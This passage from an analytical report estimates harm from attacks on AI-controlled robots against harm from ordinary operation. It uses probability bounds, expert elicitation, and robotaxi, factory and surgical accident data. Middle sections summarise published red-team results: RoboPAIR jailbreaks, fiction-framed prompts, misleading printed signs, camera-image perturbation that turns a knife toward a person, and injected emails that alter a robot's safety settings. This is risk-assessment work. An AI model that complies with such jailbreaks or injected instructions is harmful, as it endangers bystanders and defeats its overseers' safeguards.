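The highest estimates, though, could be right only if under-reporting were extreme. Failure-First assumes 0.01 attempts an hour, of which 10% succeed. On those assumptions, a million robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would suffer four million successful attacks annually, and it is hard to believe that almost all of them went unnoticed. The real rate of serious attempts is probably far lower, which would strengthen Failure-First's conclusion that ordinary use causes most of the harm.

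### What an empty record proves

Suppose analysts have watched a large number of robots and found no harmful attack at all. This doesn't show that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If harmful attacks happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* robot-years is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have had only a 5% chance:

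**e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / T**

If one million robot-years pass without a harmful attack, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 per million robot-years. This is strong evidence that harmful attacks on single robots are rare. The invented fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots had 0.1 such attacks a year, or 100 per million robot-years, so this record would show that the figure was more than 30 times too high. If attacks occurred at the upper bound and had a severity of 20, they would cause 0.06 units of expected harm a year in that fleet, compared with 8 from ordinary use.

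The calculation is very different for a fleet compromise. A million robot-years might consist of 250,000 robots watched for four years. If they all run on five shared platforms, each with its own software and cloud service, a flaw in one platform exposes 50,000 robots at once. The number of independent chances for a fleet compromise is then closer to 5 × 4 = 20 platform-years than to a million:

**3 / 20 = 0.15 fleet compromises per platform-year**

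That is about one compromise every seven years on each platform. The invented fleet had one every 20 years, and at that rate there would be a 37% chance of no compromises in 20 platform-years, so the clean record can't rule that rate out. If each compromise has a 10% chance of causing harm with a severity of 2,000, as in the invented fleet, the bound allows up to 30 units of expected harm a year, nearly four times the harm from ordinary use.

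| | Attacks on single robots | Fleet compromises |
|---|---|---|
| What the clean record contains | 1,000,000 robot-years | 20 platform-years |
| 95% upper bound | 3 harmful attacks per million robot-years | 0.15 compromises per platform-year |
| Most expected harm the bound allows in the invented fleet | 0.06 units a year | 30 units a year |
| Expected harm from ordinary use | 8 units a year | 8 units a year |

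Adding more robots to the same five platforms would tighten the left-hand bound, but only more years or more platforms would tighten the right-hand one. The 30 units are an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true figure could be close to zero.

Both bounds assume the analysts would have noticed any attack. If they notice only one in ten, each bound becomes ten times higher. For attacks on single robots this hardly matters, since 0.6 units is still much less than 8. For fleet compromises, the bound rises to 1.5 per platform-year, which is so high that the record is practically useless. A compromise that hurt many people would be hard to miss, but one where the intruder only looked around could easily go unnoticed.

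### Substitutes for a count

Because records of attacks on robots are sparse, analysts often borrow figures from cyberattacks in general. In the UK government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses said they had suffered a cyber breach or attack in the previous year, and phishing was by far the most common kind. To estimate attacks on robots from this figure, an analyst would also need to know what share of the attackers reached a system that controls robots and what share of those then did anything with it, which the survey doesn't report. If the shares were 1% and 10%, a typical business would have about 0.0004 such attacks a year. If they were 10% and 50%, it would have about 0.02, or 50 times as many.

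ESET's figures have the same limitation. The company has blocked more than 3,000 malicious "skills", which are add-ons that tell AI agents how to do particular tasks, and has flagged another 25,000 as suspicious. Janosik says these numbers concern AI software in general rather than embodied AI.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database over a network, without logging in or waiting for the user to do anything. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. With so many exploitable flaws, either many attacks go undetected or few people have wanted to carry them out.

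Researchers can also set up a decoy and see who attacks it. In 2019, the security company Trend Micro built a fake factory with a robot workstation and left it exposed to the internet for about seven months. It attracted two ransomware attacks, as well as people who used its computers for fraud and to mine cryptocurrency. That is about 3.4 ransomware attacks a year, but the factory's security was deliberately poor. The intruders' behaviour may be more useful than the rate, since most of them seem to have wanted money, and moving a robot arm dangerously would have earned them nothing. Researchers also learn little from a decoy about attackers who target a particular company, because those attackers have no reason to visit a fake one.

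Structured expert judgement is the most developed substitute. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and other organisations approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons at a workshop and estimated again.

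The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about an attack's chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a count has no upper limit. One expert apparently ignored the baseline they had received and gave a value one third as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The wide ranges would matter even if every expert had the same best guess. For quantities, the researchers use a PERT distribution, a curve defined by a lowest possible value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest possible value *b*. Its average is

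**Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

Suppose an expert thinks that the invented fleet will most likely face 2 attempts a year, but could face anywhere from 0.1 to 50. The mean is (0.1 + 4 × 2 + 50) / 6, or about 9.7 attempts. Each attempt carries 1 unit of expected harm, so attacks on single robots would cause about 9.7 units, more than the 8 from ordinary use, even though the expert's best guess was only 2 attempts. Most of the mean comes from the upper limit of 50, which the expert probably thought about least.

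Language models can produce such estimates much more cheaply. In the SaferAI study, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five simulated experts on questions with known answers, such as how often a given AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. Estimates from the two strongest commercial models correlated closely with the true success rates (0.91 to 0.98). But the plausible ranges given by the simulated experts contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

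These tests are encouraging for estimating attack success rates, but they don't validate estimates of how many attacks will happen. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, the two kinds of panel disagreed most about open-ended counts and the distant future, and an estimate of fleet compromises over the next 20 years involves both.

Less formal forecasts are even harder to use. Recorded Future calls a major incident within a decade "almost certain". If that means a 95% chance, the implied rate is about 0.3 incidents a year worldwide. That is 0.3 per million robot-years if the forecast covers one million robots, or 0.03 if it covers ten million. Recorded Future doesn't specify which robots it covers, so a company can't work out its own share. The only real attack on robots it cites in support is the one on Ecovacs vacuums.

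### Attack rates now that AI can help with hacking

Even a perfect count of past attacks could be out of date. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that developing an attack has fixed costs that are mostly the same whether a product has a hundred users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. If AI lowers those costs, obscure products, including many robots, also become worth attacking.

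Suppose that developing an attack on a robot mower takes $20,000 of an expert's time, and that each hijacked mower is worth $20 to a criminal. The attack is profitable only if the criminal can reach more than 1,000 mowers. If AI cuts the development cost to a fifth, the threshold falls to 200. (These figures are invented.) Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could see 267 Hookii mowers connected to the company's server, so attacking a fleet of that size would become profitable. This reasoning applies less to someone who wants to hurt people, because that person doesn't need the attack to make money.

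The Hookii findings come from a test of how much AI helps with hacking. The researchers gave an AI hacking agent the names of three products: the Hookii mower, a powered exoskeleton for hikers and a window-cleaning robot. Guided by a human operator, the agent helped find 38 flaws, including a password shared by every Hookii mower. The researchers say the agent worked three to five times faster than experts would have.

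The researchers also claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but their own evidence partly contradicts this. A separate team examined the exoskeleton without the agent and got similar results in about five hours. The times are approximate and the comparison wasn't controlled. A speed-up of three to five times would still be important, but it is much smaller than a reduction from months to hours. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the agent.

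Azdoufal's case may be better evidence because he wasn't trying to prove anything. He was using an ordinary AI coding assistant to understand how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums. He didn't need to be a robot-security specialist, but he is a software engineer, so his case doesn't show that a complete novice could do the same.

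Defenders can use AI as well. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) tested the Alias Robotics agent against a humanoid and a robot mower. Without extra protection, the agent succeeded 79% of the time against the humanoid and 75% against the mower. With a defence system that includes its own AI agent, its success rates fell to 14% and 8%. Attackers would therefore need more than five times as many attempts for the same number of successes against the humanoid. Alias Robotics also develops the defence system, so an independent test would be more convincing, and the lower rates apply only to robots that have the system.

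AI could also help manufacturers find flaws in a robot before they sell it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs in a body of code without hints. Anthropic ran that test on its own models, and the code wasn't from a robot. The effect of such tools on the attack rate depends largely on whether manufacturers fix the flaws they find. Only about half of the robot flaws in the hacking community's database have a confirmed fix.

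None of these tests measures how many people will attack robots. Murray and colleagues ask experts who estimate attack frequency to consider that AI may let existing attackers make more attempts and may also attract less skilled people who couldn't have attacked before. These newcomers may have different aims. The lawyer thought the voice coming from his vacuum was a teenager's, and more attacks by bored teenagers would raise the frequency of attacks but probably lower their average severity.

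An analyst who thinks only the most recent of the four years on five platforms is still relevant has 5 platform-years of data left, which raises the upper bound on fleet compromises from 0.15 to 0.6 per platform-year. Keeping all four years gives a tighter bound, but on a rate that may no longer apply. For attacks on single robots in the invented fleet, a fourfold rise in attempts would make the expected harm equal to that from ordinary use, if nothing else changes. Such a rise is plausible if AI makes hacking three to five times faster and attackers spend the same amount of time on it, but the public record is too sparse to show whether it has happened.

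## How often an attack on a robot leads to physical harm

The second term of the formula is the share of attacks that end in harm, which the attack rate doesn't measure. Researchers have been attacking robots in laboratories for years and often report success rates above 80%, but nearly all of these successes consisted of written plans, simulated movements or spoiled tasks. These rates therefore can't simply replace the invented fleet's 5% chance of harm per attempt, which has had no evidence behind it so far.

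### Three ways to attack a robot

An attacker can give the robot misleading instructions. A "jailbreak" is wording that gets a language model to do something it would normally refuse, often by presenting the request as part of a story or game. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the robot's model reads them while doing a job for an innocent user.

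Attackers can also change what the robot sees rather than its instructions, using a printed sign, a patterned patch on a table or a small alteration to the camera images. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that changes to the surroundings avoid digital defences altogether and can keep working after a software update. For example, an attacker needs no password to put up a sign where the robot's camera will see it.

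Ordinary network intrusion relies on stolen passwords or software flaws, like those in the Yarbo mowers and the Unitree robots. An intruder with full control can send movement commands directly, however well the model refuses bad requests. Attackers can also combine intrusion with attacks on the model. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder could alter a robot's images as the robot sends them to a cloud computer over public Wi-Fi.

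### RoboPAIR's 100%

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that uses one language model to write and rewrite requests until the robot's model accepts them. In tests of seven harmful actions, each tried five times on each of three systems, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system. Plain requests for the same actions succeeded 5, 1 and 3 times out of 35.

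Success meant something different for each system. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model, was given short video clips and had to write plans that would be dangerous if a car followed them. No car was involved. The Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, had to carry out actions that served the request. In the bomb task, this meant choosing a spot near a person and explaining the choice. The Go2, Unitree's robot dog, was the only system that had to make the requested movement. It "delivered a bomb" by walking forward a metre and sitting down, a movement that is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb.

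The 100% success rate is uncertain even as a measure of compliance. The 35 trials were five repeats of each of seven actions, so they are probably not fully independent. Even if they were, a true success rate as low as 92% could plausibly have produced the same result.

Fazl Barez describes similar tests in the Oxford Martin School article. The robots refused direct commands to hit someone, but a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive when the researchers presented the request as fiction. These tests again counted a plan as a success, and Barez doesn't give the number of trials. He and the RoboPAIR researchers also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), the *Science Robotics* paper that Penn Engineering described. The tests may overlap, so an analyst shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

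### Signs, knives and coding agents

*CHAI* (2025) tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle. The researchers parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the correct command was to stop, and put up a sign telling it to go ahead. When GPT-4o controlled the vehicle, it chose to proceed 88% of the time with the sign on the parked vehicle, 93% with the sign off to the side, and 4% with no sign. InternVL, an open model, proceeded 54%, 42% and 17% of the time in the same three conditions.

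The CHAI researchers describe an attack as successful if it makes the vehicle drive into the obstacle, but they appear to have calculated these rates from photographs taken by the vehicle's camera, so the rates count bad commands rather than collisions. In one case, GPT-4o output both a warning that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward and a command to proceed. The researchers also tested complete landings, but only in a simulator, where a drone had to choose between two roofs. It always landed on the clear roof until they put a sign on the one covered in debris, and then it landed on the debris in 92% of runs.

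ANNIE comes closer to measuring danger to people. Huang and colleagues object that many earlier studies counted any failed task as a safety failure, even if the robot had only stalled. They instead based their definition of a successful attack on ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work alongside people, and sorted safety violations into three levels. They attacked two models that control robot arms, Baku and ACT, by altering the camera images in nine simulated tasks, with 20 test sequences per task.

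| Level | What counted as a successful attack | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous tool came too close to a person | 83% | 60% |
| Dangerous | An object moved too fast, or the gripper opened at the wrong time | 60% | 43% |
| Risky | The robot touched something it was supposed to avoid | 53% | 47% |

These are averages of the results for individual tasks, which ranged from 10% to 100%. The paper's introduction gives 52% for critical violations and 67% for dangerous ones, but the task results for the two models together average about 72% and 52%.

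Huang and colleagues then used a real robot arm holding a knife. They applied the attack to recorded video rather than a live camera feed, calculated the resulting movements and replayed them on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, controlled a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. The arm reached an unsafe state in 72% to 94% of tasks, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, and no model refused a task.

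Sun and Zhang's definition of "unsafe" is broad. It includes drawing offensive pictures and changing a settings file so that one of the arm's joints can turn only 40 degrees instead of 320, which counts as a success as soon as the agent saves the file. The percentages imply that 17 of the 36 tasks were ordinary requests in dangerous surroundings, where any harm would be unintentional. Without those tasks, the success rate for actual attacks is 74% to 94%, based on only 18 or 19 tasks per setting. On a real arm, GPT-6 Astra completed all five tasks, each tried once. It wiped one memory module with a wet tissue, poured water over another and made three offensive drawings. They don't treat these five trials as an estimate of a failure rate, and none of the tasks involved hurting a person.

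Some of the highest attack success rates measure how often robots fail at their tasks. A factory owner would care about these failures, but they provide little evidence about injuries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports 100% success in simulation for a printed patch, but it counted task failure as a successful attack. The robot also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% of the time with a harmless one. When the researchers showed a patch to a real arm, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed still. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch cut a real arm's success on two tasks from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8%, with 50 trials per condition.

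### From an attempt to an injury

Suppose an outsider tries to make a warehouse robot hit someone. Five things have to go wrong. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that everything listed above it has already happened.

| Link | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reaches the robot | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The model complies | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The robot can do the act | 0.5 | 0.09 |
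| A person is within reach | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Physical limits fail | 0.2 | 0.0018 |

The attempt has a 0.18% chance of hurting someone, or about 1 in 556. A laboratory that tested only whether the model complied would report an attack success rate of 90%, which is 500 times higher. Failure-First's 10% and 42.9% are also compliance rates.

An attacker who can watch the robot and wait for a person to come close raises the fourth link from 0.1 to 1, and the product to 0.018. If the same attacker makes 20 tries and they are independent, the chance of at least one injury is

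**1 − (1 − 0.018)^20 ≈ 30%**

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker who fails to get into a robot once will probably fail again. If 20% of attackers can always get in and the rest never can, the chance of an injury in 20 tries falls to 17%. If the physical limits also either always hold or always fail on a given robot, the chance falls to 4%, because an attacker can never cause an injury with a robot whose limits hold.

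In the invented fleet, this assumption determines whether attacks or ordinary use causes more harm. Suppose the fleet's two attacks a year are campaigns of 20 tries each, and the company shuts down the robots after the first injury. With a severity of 20, the results are as follows.

| What stays the same across the 20 tries | Chance of an injury per campaign | Expected harm a year from attacks |
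|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all tries are independent) | 30% | 12 units |
| Whether the attacker can reach the robot | 17% | 6.8 units |
| Whether the attacker can reach it and whether the limits work | 4% | 1.6 units |

Ordinary use causes 8 units of harm a year, which attacks exceed only in the first row. The 30% applies to a whole campaign, so multiplying it by the number of tries would count the tries twice.

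### Which links researchers have measured

Compliance is by far the best-measured link, and more tests of it would now add little to the estimate, because raising the compliance rate from 0.9 to 1 would raise the product only from 0.0018 to 0.002. Some compliance tests also don't produce a usable rate. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, but that result depends heavily on how many commands the testers tried.

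There is some evidence on how often a robot that doesn't refuse a harmful command can carry it out. Sun and Zhang recorded refusals separately from failed attempts and found no refusals, so the 6% to 28% of tasks that didn't end in an unsafe state must all have been failed attempts. Earlier systems failed more often. PAIR, the chatbot attack from which RoboPAIR was developed, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal because it misused the planner's commands. In *TRAP* (2026), a patch on a table got a real robot to complete the attacker's whole task in 5 of 15 trials, and two kinds of patch did so in 19 and 17 of 50 trials when objects partly covered them. A probability of 0.5 for this link is therefore reasonable, but the tasks weren't attempts to hit people.

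There is hardly any data on the other three links. Experimenters give themselves access to the robot, so their results don't show how often a stranger would get in. The chance of getting in also depends on who is attacking. For a worker who already gives the robot instructions, the first link is 1, which raises the product fivefold to 0.009. How often a person is within the robot's reach depends on the workplace, and a company could measure it with cameras or a stopwatch.

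None of these experiments measured how often working physical limits fail under attack. Most of ANNIE's violations are situations that such limits are meant to prevent, so its rates show how often a safeguard would be needed rather than how often it would fail. Contact doesn't always cause injury. VnExpress' *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* describes a staged video in which a humanoid fired a pellet gun at the experimenter after first refusing. The pellet hit him in the chest, startling but not injuring him.

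### One attack can break several links

An analyst who takes the five numbers from separate studies will usually miss how they affect each other.

The Go2's model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the RoboPAIR researchers found that a jailbreak could make it do so, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path. One attack therefore broke both the compliance link and the safeguard. If the last link is 1 instead of 0.2, the product rises from 0.0018 to 0.009. The Jackal's planner, by contrast, couldn't adjust the sensors or control any component that didn't use a learned model. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both robots, but the consequences of a jailbreak could be quite different.

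Settings files create a similar weakness. Sun and Zhang's agents read a file that sets the arm's joint limits and maximum speed, and an email could cause an agent to change it. In their example, the change reduced the arm's range of movement, which is more of a nuisance than a danger, but an attacker might be able to raise a speed limit in the same way. The change would also remain in the file for later jobs, after the attack had ended.

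Dependence can also protect people. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot can use a monitored stop, which halts it when a person enters its workspace. If it does, an attacker who waits for a person to approach is acting when the robot is most likely to stop. The estimate of 0.018 for the patient attacker would then be too high, because the probability of the last link should be lower when a person is there.

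Ma and colleagues warn that small errors can grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement, and the outcome also depends on the surroundings. A single average probability for "the robot can do the act" may therefore combine near-certain success in an empty aisle with very unlikely success in a crowded corner. The analyst should calculate the two separately if people are much more common in one place than the other.

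### What physical safeguards change

Force limits mainly affect the last link, though they can also reduce severity. They help little if the arm is holding a knife or hot tea. They don't help if an attacker gets a cleaning robot to mix bleach and ammonia, a household danger that Sinha and colleagues mention, because the robot wouldn't have to touch anyone.

A related safeguard lets people and robots share a space by slowing the robot as they get closer. Whether it still works during an attack depends on where it gets its information. A program that detects people in camera images may fail if an attacker alters those images, but a laser scanner wired to its own controller should still work.

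An emergency stop works only if someone presses it in time and the robot responds. An arm moving at one metre a second travels a metre if a bystander takes a second to find the button. The stop should also cut power to the motors without going through the robot's main computer. Yarbo mowers lacked this protection, and Makris showed that he could restart them remotely after their owners had pressed stop.

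Safeguards can also act earlier in the chain. *RoboSafe* (2025) tested software that checks each action a model proposes before the robot carries it out. Against a jailbreak based on role-playing, the software reduced the share of harmful actions carried out to 5.22% on average. If that rate replaced the 0.9 in the invented chain, the product would fall to about 0.0001, or one injury in 10,000 attempts. *RoboSafe* attributes the result to checking what the robot observes and has already done, without relying on the attacker's instructions. That reasoning is convincing for jailbreaks but much less so for altered scenes, because false observations could also mislead the checker.

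Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, plus a physical brake that works when the AI fails. Robey and colleagues call for several layers of protection, and *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues for keeping such protections separate from the model. If two safeguards each fail 20% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail in 4% of cases. Adding the second safeguard then lowers the product from 0.0018 to 0.00036. If both depend on one camera and the attacker has blinded it, the second may add nothing.

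### Do laboratory rates overstate the danger?

Laboratory tests give attackers many advantages. Huang and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each task, using about 240 demonstrations, and the method worked poorly on tasks it wasn't trained on. They also had full access to the robot's control model. Without that access, their success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that RoboPAIR and related methods need a lot of computing power and significant access to the target.

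A real robot's mechanical redundancy and the smoothing of its movements may also partly make up for bad decisions by its model, according to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025). However, the patch attack still spoiled every task in the paper's small test on a real robot.

The objection is weak for jailbreaks because simple ones also worked. Fixed wording that the RoboPAIR researchers wrote by hand succeeded in 30 to 35 of 35 trials on each system, and an attacker with little skill could reuse it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that text attacks on robot control models often keep working over long sequences of actions.

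Real attackers can also keep trying. A method that works 10% of the time, like the attack on ACT without full access, has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. But a failed attack on a robot is often visible, unlike a failed attempt to trick a chatbot at home. If each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, the chance of success within 20 tries drops to about 52%. Huang and colleagues measured how smoothly an attacked arm moves partly because jerky movements are easier to notice.

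Attackers can also choose the weakest system, and how much they gain depends on which weakness they look for. With the sign on the parked vehicle, choosing GPT-4o instead of picking one of the two models at random would raise CHAI's chance of fooling the model only from 71% to 88%. In the invented chain, choosing a robot with no working physical limits would raise the attacker's chances fivefold.

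The critics are therefore right that we can infer very little about injuries from a 90% success rate, but the low product for a single careless attempt can also mislead. Suppose 19 of every 20 attackers try once, with a 0.18% chance of hurting someone, and the other waits for people to be nearby and makes 20 independent tries, with a 30% chance overall. The average is about 1.7% per attacker, and the persistent attacker accounts for 90% of it. With two attackers a year and a severity of 20, attacks on single robots would cause about 0.7 units of expected harm a year in the invented fleet, compared with 8 from ordinary use. About two-thirds of the attackers would have to be persistent for attacks to cause as much expected harm as ordinary use.

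## How often robots cause harm in ordinary operation

The invented fleet's figure of 8 units of harm a year from ordinary use is also not based on evidence. Accident records for several kinds of robot are much better than the records of attacks, partly because the law often requires companies to report injuries. But the machines with the longest records, such as factory arms, mostly don't use modern AI models, and robots that follow spoken instructions are too new to have many records.

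### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are the main exception, since they rely heavily on AI models and have driven many miles on public roads. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, or about 182 in total, compared with 3.77 per million for human drivers. The rates for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone are 0.01 per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

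The published percentages imply that Waymo had three of these serious crashes. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, though even the top of that range is far below the human rate. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, so the count may rise.

Waymo has a stake in these numbers, and the best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash records that operators of self-driving cars had sent to the US road safety regulator between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these, including cases where a parking-gate arm hit a car or a human was driving. From the descriptions of the remaining 736,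 they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone, a rate of 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. In another seven, nobody knew whether anyone was injured. Counting all seven as injury crashes would raise Waymo's rate to 0.42, still 72% below the human rate.

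This is good evidence, with some limits. The study hasn't been peer reviewed yet, deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo. Another study, covering 56 million driverless miles, has been peer reviewed, but most of the researchers work for Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives that study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

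Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and might have been the main contributor to another 5. Other drivers often ran into the back of it. An estimate of the harm from the AI's mistakes should probably start from those 10 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles, which is about a sixth of the rate for all crashes.

None of these rates applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes that the researchers considered reportable or possibly reportable, and it stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its crash rate might have been much worse than Waymo's, but outsiders can't tell without the mileage.

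### All harm, or only the extra harm?

In September 2026, Waymo announced that an estimated 841 people or more had avoided injuries because its cars were driving instead of humans. Waymo took the roughly 1,023 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance at its benchmark rate, subtracted the 182 its cars had, and assumed at least one injured person per crash.

The estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Waymo also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, while the IIHS researchers, who used the whole urban area and did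 not adjust for unreported crashes, got 1.27.

The researchers also left out many minor injuries that Waymo counts, so Waymo's own rate is lower in their study too. The two estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes are therefore almost the same, at 81% and 82%, even though the rates they are based on differ by more than a factor of two.

Human benchmarks also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable because people do drive that way, but they note that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate per mile, but the extra traffic they create could offset some of that benefit.

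Subtracting the human baseline greatly changes the comparison with attacks. Waymo's ordinary operation led to 182 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have caused. After the subtraction, the harm from ordinary use is negative, so a ratio of attacks to ordinary use is meaningless, and even one injury from a hijacked car would make attacks the larger source of extra harm.

Subtracting a human-driving baseline would change the estimate of harm from attacks much less than the estimate for accidents, because remote hijackers have rarely if ever hurt anyone in a human-driven taxi. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know how much harm they would add through accidents and attacks, while an engineer deciding which failures to fix needs the total harm from both. Subtracting the baseline from accidents but not from attacks would mislead either of them.

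### Industrial and warehouse robots

Larry Layne of the US government's institute for workplace safety searched the national register of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and in 78% of cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched reports of severe injuries that employers submitted to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mainly severed fingers or caused fractures of the head and torso, while the mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

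To calculate a rate, an analyst has to estimate how many robots were working. The US had very roughly 300,000 industrial robots in service in an average year between 2015 and 2022, or 2.4 million robot-years. The 54 accidents with stationary robots amount to about 22 per million robot-years. This rate is too low because OSHA's reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes, including Michigan and Indiana, where car factories use many robots. If the missing states have half of the country's robots, the rate is about 45 per million. The death rate is roughly 10 per million robot-years, based on an average of about 150,000 robots over 26 years.

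Some of these machines replaced dangerous manual work. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found that American areas with more exposure to industrial robots had fewer work injuries. A typical difference in exposure corresponded to about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. Although factory robots still kill people, they may therefore also have negative expected harm when measured against the human baseline.

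In warehouses, robots may cause most of their harm without touching anyone. In 2020, the investigative news organisation Reveal analysed internal Amazon records and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots. It blamed the pace of work, because workers had to pick items much faster when robots brought the shelves to them. Amazon disputed this explanation. Gordon Burtch and colleagues later found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. The results are hard to reconcile, and the two groups defined serious injuries differently.

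Layne's and Sanders's counts would not include a strained back, since no robot hit the worker. Including such injuries in the harm from ordinary use could greatly increase the total. Amazon's warehouses recorded several serious injuries per 100 workers each year, compared with one severe accident per 22,000 robot-years.

### Surgical robots

Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues studied 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, together about 90 per 100,000 operations. The causes included broken pieces that fell into patients and electrical sparks that burned tissue.

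This rate could be too high or too low. Many problems go unreported, but a report doesn't show that the robot was to blame, and some of the patients would have died or been injured in conventional surgery too. The FDA warns against using its reports to calculate rates. The rate also doesn't apply to warehouses, because every surgical patient is within the robot's reach for the whole operation.

| Machine and period | Harm counted | Exposure | Approximate rate | Modern AI models? |
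|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, to June 2026 | 182 injury crashes | 271.3 million miles | 0.67 per million miles | Yes |
| Waymo robotaxis, 2021–2024 | 14 injury crashes that people would normally report | 50 million miles | 0.28 per million miles | Yes |
| US stationary robots, 2015–2022 | 54 severe accidents | 2.4 million robot-years | 22 to 45 per million robot-years | Rarely |
| US workplace robots, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 4 million robot-years | 10 per million robot-years | Almost never |
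| Surgical robots, 2000–2013 | 1,535 deaths and injuries | 1.7 million operations | 90 per 100,000 operations | No |

Most of the factory arms in these records repeated movements that a technician had programmed. Surgeons controlled the surgical robots' instruments from a console, so the robots made no judgements of their own. Conventional software directed Amazon's older warehouse robots along markers on the floor, though the company said in 2025 that it had started using an AI model to coordinate their routes. None of these machines interprets a spoken order to "stack one more box". The records are therefore evidence about the harm that moving machinery does, and provide little evidence about an AI model's judgement.

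Robots that perceive their surroundings can fail in ways that purely programmed arms can't. In November 2023, a robot that handled boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it, apparently because it misidentified him as a box.

### Injuries that never reach the records

Layne and Sanders had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot". If an employer wrote that a "machine" or a "transfer arm" crushed someone's hand, the search would have missed the case. The search could also include accidents that merely happened near a robot, but this error is easier to correct because a researcher can read each description and discard those cases.

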